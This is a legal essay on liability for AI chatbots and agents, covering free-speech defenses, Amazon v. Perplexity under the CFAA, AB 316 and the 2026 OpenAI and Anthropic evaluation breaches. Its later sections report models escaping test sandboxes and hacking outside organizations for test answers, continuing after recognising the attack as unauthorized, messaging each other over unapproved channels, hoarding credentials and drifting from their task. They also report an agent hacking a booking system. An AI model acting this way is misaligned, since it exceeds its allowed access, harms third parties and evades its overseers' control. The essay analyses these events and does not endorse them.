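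The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects even speech that allegedly leads to a suicide. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court for central Florida refused to dismiss the case on that ground. According to Futurism, she wrote that the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She did dismiss the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

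Conway left open whether chatbot output can be speech. Hilbert quotes her as "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage", and Payne (2025) reports for the Associated Press that she rejected the argument "at least for now". She also allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

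The judge's skepticism that the chatbot's words are speech is hard to reconcile with the older cases. Setzer read the messages, and their meaning affected him. Treating them as speech would not defeat every claim, since a duty to check a user's age has little to do with any particular message. But a claim that the chatbot should have written something different is about its words, unlike a complaint about an unauthorized purchase.

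### The Florida State University suits

Courts may soon have to decide the question in another group of Florida cases. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack. She has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to escape her claims. In a motion described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI also argued that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. A judge could accept either of these arguments without deciding the constitutional question.

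Reese Gourley, who survived the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the First Amendment defense in these cases.

Florida is also pursuing OpenAI itself. Rinkerman (2026) describes a criminal investigation by the state's attorney general and a civil suit, the first of its kind by a state, against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September a federal judge sent the civil suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The suit concerns consumer protection, but state judges could use it to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

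Courts sometimes refuse to protect instructions even when a person must read them and decide to act before any harm occurs. If the reader's decision were the only test, OpenAI would have a strong defense, since the shooter read ChatGPT's answers and then chose to kill. *Corley* cites one decision that protected a magazine's description of a dangerous sex act and another that refused to protect instructions for building a bomb. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the appeal, that it intended to help murderers.

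OpenAI can answer that nobody at the company intended to help this one. It can also cite *Winter*, which held that the publisher, Putnam, had no duty to check what a book said. The plaintiffs' best reply is that Putnam sold a finished book to strangers, whereas OpenAI's software composed each answer for one person and could have ended the conversation. If a court accepts that reply, OpenAI's duty to watch for danger will come from its control over the product, even though the product's output is words.

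A victory for OpenAI would establish, at most, that the Constitution protects answers that a person reads and decides whether to act on. It would not much help providers whose AI agents buy things or log in to other people's systems.

### When no human reads the output

Most of the arguments for protecting model output depend on a person sending or receiving it. Listeners' rights do not help with an order that only a server receives. Users' right to speak covers an email that the user wanted to send, but the woman in the refund case had no message for the second seller except an offer to buy, and she had not approved the price. The developer could say that its training choices express its values, but courts do not treat a car's brakes as speech, even though the carmaker also chose how cautiously they should work.

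Some free-speech arguments remain valid. An AI agent often summarizes public web pages that its user never sees. A law that kept AI agents off news or political sites would therefore restrict what people can learn, even though software does the reading. This argument would not excuse the staff login, because the court in *Corley* recognized that owners may keep unauthorized people out of their property.

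A provider that publishes the source code of its harness can also claim protection for the publication, since other programmers can learn from the code. That claim is harder to make for a model's weights, because people learn very little from reading them. In either case, the right to publish would not protect what the software does when someone runs it.

Providers can also object when a law covers much more than purchases and logins. The Second Circuit made the trial court limit its order against AVCO to automatic trading systems. A statute requiring a license for every AI agent, including those that only do research or help people write, would be too broad in the same way.

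What courts should do is less clear when machines read each other's words. Suppose other customers' shopping agents read the false review and avoid the shop, though no human ever sees the accusation. The shop loses sales because of what the review says. The agents are gathering information for people who were entitled to read the review themselves, so it makes sense to treat the review as speech and apply ordinary defamation rules, including the requirement to prove fault. The hidden text in a prompt injection attack may also be plain English that only a model reads, but its author is trying to trigger a payment without the user's knowledge and has no better claim to protection than AVCO had for its trading signals.

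## Whose act it is, the user's or the provider's

A provider that cannot claim that its AI agent's output is speech can still argue that someone else performed the act. The AI company Perplexity made this argument successfully after Amazon sued it over an AI agent that shops in Amazon's online store. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the agent's users, not Perplexity, were probably the ones accessing Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had considered how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents.

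Section 230 played no part in the case, but the ruling can still protect a provider from liability much as that statute can, because a claim fails against a company that did not do the act.

### How the assistant shops

Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which receive Amazon's pages only as these images. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser on the user's computer makes the requests to Amazon.

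Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and repeated this afterward. Comet's agent accessed the store anyway, and Amazon had trouble detecting it. Browsers normally send websites a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal the agent. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon had blocked the agent once.

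Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. The electronic evidence company HaystackID reports that the complaint accused Comet of presenting itself as Chrome, logging in to accounts with the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and putting customer data at risk. Perplexity replied in a blog post, "Bullying Is Not Innovation". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Amazon had launched its own AI agents that year.

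### The injunction and *Power Ventures*

To win a civil suit under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what it was authorized to do, and obtained information as a result. The plaintiff must also show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California statute.

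Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in northern California, thought the case was close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to block Comet, which helped bring the company's losses above $5,000. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected there.

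Jones Day notes that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it caused invitations to go out through Facebook to its users' friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power carried on. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA for what it did after the letter, even though its users had agreed to share the promotion. Amazon's case looked much the same, since Perplexity had permission from Amazon's customers but carried on after Amazon refused.

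Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4 the panel lifted the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and Smith (2026) read "whoever" to mean a person. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Agency law likewise treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

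That step alone did not help Perplexity, because "whoever" includes companies, and a company can break in by using a tool. Smith therefore asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. He took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or part of one. On the evidence so far, only the user's browser had entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, and he held that those activities "by themselves" were not access.

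He distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether Power was authorized. He also did not fully accept Perplexity's main precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial court refused to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to its users. The extension only collected data passively, while the Assistant moves around the site.

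Smith found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule also applies in civil suits under the CFAA, because the same words define both the crime and the civil violation. He worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, its users might be guilty of conspiring with or helping it. He thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalize shopping with an AI browser.

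The opinion is weakest on California's statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes access to a computer. Smith accepted that the statute's definition of access might be broader, but said the question was still who had accessed the computer or caused the access. He gave the same answer as before, without explaining why a company that sends the instructions for each visit does not at least help to cause the access.

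Amazon also lost on the other requirements for an injunction. It argued that shoppers would think less of Amazon because the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method. Smith found that harm abstract. He said the question of how much users would blame the Assistant was also abstract, since they had chosen to use it. He considered Amazon's evidence of security risks limited.

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, compares the case with that of Robert Morris, whose self-spreading program took down parts of the early internet in 1988. The worm was not a person either, and a court still convicted Morris under the CFAA. Masnick says the cases differ because nobody else was involved in releasing the worm, whereas a Comet user asks for the purchase. His comparison shows that calling software a tool does not settle whether it is the user's tool or the provider's.

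### Amazon's paper towels

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case before 11 judges. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes an example from the petition, in which a user types "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's software chooses Amazon, presents the saved login and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon argued that the user never decided to visit the store and that Perplexity made all the decisions.

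This is Amazon's best argument, because Smith described a user who directs the Assistant to find something on Amazon. If the user had sent a friend with the same vague request, the friend would clearly be the one who entered the store. But once a court has ruled that the software is not a person, it has to attribute the entry to either the user or the company that built the software. A user who leaves the choice of store to the software has a weaker claim to the act than one who typed "Amazon". Still, Amazon goes too far in saying that Perplexity took all the actions. The user had an Amazon account, saved the login in the browser and asked for a purchase, so they could easily have expected the software to visit Amazon.

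The woman's request in the refund case is of both kinds, because she directed the AI agent to the first shop but let it look anywhere for a replacement machine. By Amazon's argument, she visited the first shop's website and the provider visited the second seller's, even though both visits resulted from the same sentence in her request.

Amazon also complained that the panel had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The complaint has some force because who was directing the Assistant is partly a question of fact, although the meaning of "access" is a question of law, on which an appeals court owes a trial judge no deference. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association backed Amazon and argued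 that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its AI agent. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's request, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### The case for treating the user as the actor

Digital-rights groups had supported Perplexity throughout the appeal. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also joined, explained that only a browser communicates with a website's server and that Perplexity's servers never did. Smith quoted this account at length and called it the clearest description of the system. EFF welcomed the ruling, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

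In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer-crime laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). According to HaystackID, the institute sees the Ninth Circuit's ruling as a refusal to extend those laws to tools that automate people's access to their own information.

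These groups are persuasive about ordinary browsers. Perplexity compared the Assistant with Apple's Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout, and nobody thinks Apple enters Amazon's computers when Safari does this. The comparison gets weaker as the software makes more of the decisions. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", which would not describe an autofill feature.

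If website owners could use the CFAA, a hacking statute, to exclude any software they disliked, they could shut out price-comparison tools and software that helps disabled people use the web. Techdirt mentions both as beneficiaries of the ruling. That is a good reason to keep the CFAA narrow, but it has little bearing on who should pay when an AI agent buys the wrong thing.

### Cablevision and the ticket brokers

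Courts faced similar disputes long before AI agents. Eric Goldman, writing below Kieran McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), compares the ruling with two of them.

In 2008 the Second Circuit considered a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision ran as a service. Customers chose programs with a remote control at home, and Cablevision's equipment stored the recordings. Copyright owners said that Cablevision was making illegal copies. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. On that reasoning, an act can be the user's even if the company owns every machine involved.

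The other case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), concerned software that ticket brokers used to buy seats before the public could. Goldman says the facts remain unclear. As he understands them, RMG supplied the software to the brokers, who ran it themselves, but RMG also routed their purchase requests through many of its own internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

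Goldman asks whether, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. He also says Amazon might beat Perplexity on other legal theories, as Ticketmaster beat RMG. The cases might be consistent if a provider becomes the actor once it helps its users enough, though he calls that threshold "undefined and currently invisible". He expects inconsistent rulings and high defense costs.

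RMG's internet addresses revealed its role because its own machines stood between the brokers and Ticketmaster. Perplexity, by contrast, allegedly disguised its agent as an ordinary browser, which made Amazon's blocks less effective but did not put a Perplexity server between the user and Amazon. A user who asks an agent for paper towels also gives a much vaguer instruction than Cablevision's customers, who chose the exact program to record.

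### An agent on the provider's servers

Suppose Perplexity moved the whole Assistant, including the browser, onto its own servers. The user would log in once, type the same request and close the laptop. Perplexity's computers would then fetch Amazon's pages and place the order.

Several law firms think the change could matter. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that AI agents carry greater risk if their traffic does not pass through the user's computer. It interprets *Power Ventures* as turning on the fact that the defendant's own systems sent the messages. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their AI agents visit. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives similar advice and says the holding is narrow and does not create a safe harbor.

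Amazon would probably have the better case if the Assistant ran on Perplexity's computers. A Perplexity computer would itself enter Amazon's system, and *Power Ventures* still binds trial judges in the circuit. Tung's comparison to a user handing over a key would also fit well. Perplexity could answer that *Cablevision* treated customers as the ones acting when they used a company's equipment, though that was a copyright case from another circuit. It could add that users face the same risk of criminal charges wherever the software runs.

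The location of the browser is a poor basis for assigning responsibility. Whether the browser runs on the user's laptop or the provider's servers, the user types the same words, the same model picks the same product, and Amazon receives the same order. A provider could gain protection by moving the browser to the user's laptop while keeping every decision on its own servers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) predicts that courts in later cases will consider how autonomous the AI agent is and how much control its developer has over particular visits. Those facts are more relevant to responsibility, but they are harder to establish early in a lawsuit than the route a request took.

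Smith left room for such a test by declining to decide whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. The trial court may soon have to consider different facts. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon accused Perplexity in court of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Proof that those servers had contacted Amazon's directly would remove the main factual basis of the August ruling.

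### Claims that remain against the provider

In its August ruling, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence at that stage. Smith wrote that the court was not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents and had not considered whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims.

Wilson Sonsini lists some of the claims that remain possible. One is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, here a server. Another is tortious interference, under which Amazon could argue that Perplexity knowingly led customers to break their contracts with Amazon. This claim works even if every visit was the customer's own act, because it does not require Perplexity to have entered anything. The firm also mentions the federal ban on getting around technical locks, the law under which Eric Corley lost his case over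 a DVD program.

Tort law is also less likely to force a choice between the user and the provider. Both can be liable for the same loss, and a company can be careless in designing a product that someone else operates. The woman in the refund case could count as the buyer of the coffee machine and still sue the provider for leaving out a spending check. A ruling that the user acted therefore protects a provider most under a statute that applies only to the person who did a particular thing, as the CFAA applies to the person who accessed a computer.

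Providers may still cite the ruling in disputes over Section 230. They could argue that if the user acts through the AI agent, the user also supplied its words and the provider merely carried them. That would extend the ruling well beyond what the court decided. The ruling concerned an agent entering a website, which is a different act from inventing an accusation. Section 230 also does not protect a company that is partly responsible for a statement, even if the user is responsible too.

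Nor does the ruling explain what to do about intrusions that no user requested, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What users face

Section 230 protects users as well as providers, but a ruling that the user did the act gives users no such protection. Techdirt warns that the decision shifts liability rather than removing it, and that website owners who want to keep AI agents out now know whom to pursue. Masnick thinks fear of a public backlash may be all that keeps Amazon from pursuing users. But he notes that record companies spent years suing their own customers, and that a threatening letter can work without a lawsuit.

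Contract claims are the most obvious risk for users. Smith noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, the provisions on AI agents in those terms apply to Amazon's users, including those who "allow, enable, or cause" an agent's deployment, but not to outsiders such as Perplexity. The customer may therefore have breached terms that do not bind Perplexity. Amazon could close the customer's account, which would be a serious penalty for many people.

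Amazon is unlikely to win large damages from an ordinary shopper, since it would struggle to show that one order of paper towels cost it much. A business that sends out AI agents in bulk faces more risk. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. hiQ did well under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but a trial judge later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

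A CFAA claim against a shopper would also be difficult. Account holders have Amazon's permission to enter their own accounts, and the IAPP article argues that under *Van Buren* a breach of the site's terms does not by itself end that permission. The $5,000 threshold would stop most suits against a single household. The risk would grow if Amazon wrote to a particular customer to withdraw permission, because Power became liable by continuing after such a letter. Smith wanted to protect users from criminal charges, but he named them as the people who access the site, so their protection depends on these other limits, none of which he ruled on.

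Goldman doubts that any rule would avoid serious drawbacks. If every website could enforce its own ban on AI agents, people might have to study each site's terms before sending one there. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website operators need some legal power to keep hostile software out.

A user who ends up in court may lack the evidence for a defense. HaystackID points out that the user may hold only the prompt and part of the session history, while the provider holds much of the record of what the AI agent saw and did. If the provider is not a party to the suit, the user may need a subpoena to get those records, and the provider may already have deleted them under its ordinary schedule.

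## How responsibility should move as autonomy grows

When a shopper asks an AI agent to buy paper towels, a court can sensibly consider whether the agent's visit to the shop counts as hers. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. Nobody at either company had chosen those organizations as targets, and no customer took part. If responsibility depends on who gave the order, nobody is responsible for these intrusions, and holding the companies liable would require another basis.

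### The July 2026 intrusions

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the most its models could do, it had left out some safeguards that its commercial products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then returned to the goal of solving the task. Other agents declined to take part.

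Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not name the system's owner. OpenAI reports that it began investigating on July 19 after one of its own security alerts, and linked its models to the break-in the next day. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, however, OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. On either account, OpenAI found out days after its models had broken in.

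What OpenAI's staff knew earlier may matter more. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an unapproved channel to exchange messages with other agents. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of those messages, and the tests resumed. The company had automated monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

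Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which showed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, with the earliest cases in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment. The first two organizations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions. One model continued its attack even after identifying the target as a real company in its reasoning, while the newest of the three models stopped.

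### Intent without a human order

A person who knowingly did what these models did would probably have committed a crime. But the CFAA provisions that best fit a break-in cover only intentional access to a computer. Techdirt reports a consensus that the companies are unlikely to have violated the CFAA, partly because no human decided to break in.

Some lawyers think prosecutors could still try. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a CFAA provision about a person who "recklessly causes damage". Running a highly capable model with its safeguards off might well be reckless, but under that provision only the damage can be reckless, and the access that led to it must still be intentional.

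Their two precedents are limited because both defendants meant to reach other people's machines. Robert Morris meant his worm to spread to other people's computers, though not to crash the early internet. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker chose to send a software update to its customers' cars, though not to damage them. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its models to stay inside the test. Anthropic's case is a little closer to the precedents, since its prompts did order an attack, but only on a fictional target.

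Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) discusses willful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The law firm thinks this could matter when someone gives a capable AI agent a vague goal and takes care not to learn how the agent pursues it. It expects intent to be much harder to prove when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, unless they ignored earlier warnings. OpenAI had a warning in May, but failing to pass a warning on is usually careless rather than deliberate. A prosecutor would need evidence that somebody understood the danger and chose not to investigate.

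British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offense in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorized access. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should also be an offense.

### Why negligence is likelier

A negligence claim depends on what a company should have done, whatever it intended. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that the law professor Ryan Calo doubts a criminal case would succeed, while other experts see more potential in a civil one. In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Calo says that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Without strict liability, a plaintiff would have to show fault in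 the testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

A plaintiff could use OpenAI's account to allege several possible faults. After the incident, the company measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using the harness and standing instructions from its commercial product could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI can reply that its models combined previously unknown flaws in outside software, and that it had tested the controls beforehand. This reasonably answers the complaint that it should have built a stronger barrier, but does not explain why nobody was watching the models closely once they were inside.

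Anthropic may have the weaker defense, although its models' conduct was in some ways less alarming. The models got out through a connection someone had left open. Anthropic acknowledges that testing the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Calo and Mishcon de Reya both point out that the next developer will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an intrusion. A victim must still prove a loss that negligence law compensates, and the economic-loss rule may exclude the cost of an investigation if the intruder damaged nothing.

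### What the victims and the states did

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed there was no malicious intent and that the company would not sue for now. He asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents had done. He also wanted a financial commitment, which The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* puts at $100 million.

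State officials were less forgiving. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it ran them safely. They also said it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama followed with *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), which demands, among much else, the name of every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's justice department has also served a subpoena.

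More incidents came to light in the meantime. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by the end of September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations of misconduct by its models.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. The state is suing under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and seeks civil penalties and an injunction, so it need not prove that anyone intended a break-in. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

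### AB 316

Under California's AB 316, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

The excuse that AB 316 bars comes from the law of causation. Careless defendants can sometimes escape liability if an independent event, such as a stranger's unexpected crime, came between their carelessness and the injury. The California Assembly's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the hypothetical example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software for self-driving cars. At an unmarked road closure, the software accelerates instead of stopping, and the car hits a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company cannot argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an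 independent cause that broke the link between the skipped tests and the injury.

The pedestrian must still prove every element of negligence, including that the skipped tests caused the injury. The company may present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others, such as a carmaker that provided no manual override. Legislators made this explicit in a late amendment. TechNet, a tech trade group, had objected that the bill risked creating strict liability and would remove arguments about foreseeability from the case. The final text resolves most of that objection.

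It also leaves AB 316 with a modest effect. The law bars a company from arguing that the AI did it, but the company can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the AI would do. In practice, lawyers will often present much the same evidence for both arguments. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant winning with the barred defense, and cites Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an attempt. AB 316 is most useful for stopping a company from treating a lack of human direction as a complete defense.

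One lawsuit is already testing that use. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law and cites AB 316 to preempt the defense that the agents acted alone. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

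LASST avoids one difficulty in Amazon's case against Perplexity, because no user was operating OpenAI's agents. But California's computer-crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer or causes the access. AB 316 does not establish that knowledge, so LASST will have to prove it, perhaps with the warnings from May. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. OpenAI may also point out that AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", while the agents entered Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's.

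### Provider, delegator or whoever controlled the step

AB 316 prevents everyone from blaming the software, but it does not specify whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible. That hardly matters for the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI both built and ran the models. It matters a great deal in an Australian incident that Axios describes, where a user asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

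Some would hold the provider responsible for more as the user's control shrinks. Yao's rules do this across a range of AI agents, from those that follow each of the user's directions to those that pursue an aim nobody gave them. The Australian user wanted a place in the class, but he probably didn't know that his agent could take one by hacking. The provider at least had a chance to test what its product would do when a class was full. However, if users' responsibility depended only on how closely they supervised the agent, they could reduce their responsibility by paying no attention.

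The sponsors of AB 316 base responsibility on the choice to delegate and the profit that comes from it. They argue that people who profit from AI should not be able to avoid liability by blaming its autonomy. This principle is useful because greater autonomy never excuses anyone, and a court can apply it without studying how a model works. It is less useful when several parties delegate and benefit. The Australian user delegated a task and wanted the result, while the provider delegated its customer service to software and earned money from it, so the principle doesn't determine which of them should pay.

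The law can also divide responsibility according to who controlled each step. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. This approach would suit Anthropic's intrusions, because Anthropic wrote the prompts, Irregular supplied the environment, and either could have checked the connection or read the logs. The drawback is that the victim has none of the records and must pay lawyers to find out who controlled what. Lior thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

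Assigning responsibility according to who controls each step also deals best with inattentive users. Users control whether an AI agent runs unattended or has access to a bank account, so a user who makes either choice carelessly should answer for it, even though the provider controls most of what happens afterward.

### The servant who departs from instructions

Courts have long had to decide who pays when an employee disobeys. In the English case *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival and overturned the other vehicle. His employer had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because the driver was trying to win passengers for the company. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), by contrast, the judge explained that an employer would not be liable for an employee "on a frolic of his own".

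In both cases, the court considered whose business the servant was doing. Under that approach, the break-in at Hugging Face resembles the driver's maneuver, because the models broke limits OpenAI had set but did so pursuing the score that OpenAI's test rewarded. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by eNCA, says OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law currently treats an AI agent very differently.

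If courts extended the rule to AI agents, they would have to define "scope" for a system with no motives of its own. *Agents Aren't Agents* would count every deviation as within scope, but OpenAI's records show that an agent can still depart from its assigned task. Some agents stopped working on their own test problems and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to other agents, and one noted that "we've diverged" from the original task.

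This kind of drift is a poor reason to excuse the company. A driver is responsible for a private errand because the employer did not create the tastes and friendships behind it. But an AI agent's tendency to stray comes largely from its training and the other software around it. OpenAI found that some of the misconduct had increased during training, which had rewarded it. As an AI agent strays further from its task, the case grows stronger for holding the company that shaped it responsible, rather than the user who assigned the task.

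*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) offers a test of scope that does not depend on motive. A drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship at night turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, and the dock flooded and partly sank. He was obviously not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because damage by returning sailors was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. A court could similarly consider whether harm caused by an AI agent was a characteristic risk of giving such a system those tools and that goal. Misusing a password is a characteristic risk of an agent that can search the web and log in to accounts. If a criminal took over the provider's servers and used the agent to rob a bank, the robbery would be much harder to describe that way.

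### The login to the staff system

This test helps with the third event in the refund case, in which the AI agent used a password it had found online to enter the first shop's staff system. The motive test would put the login within the scope of the woman's task, because the agent was checking on her refund. But the characteristic risk came mainly from the provider's product. She had not given the agent the password or any reason to look for one.

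The shop's claim under the CFAA would probably fail. The AI agent ran on the user's laptop, so the ruling in Perplexity's favor suggests that she, not the provider, accessed the system. But she never knew the system existed, so she did not access it intentionally, and the provider did not choose to enter it either. The CFAA could therefore leave neither of them liable.

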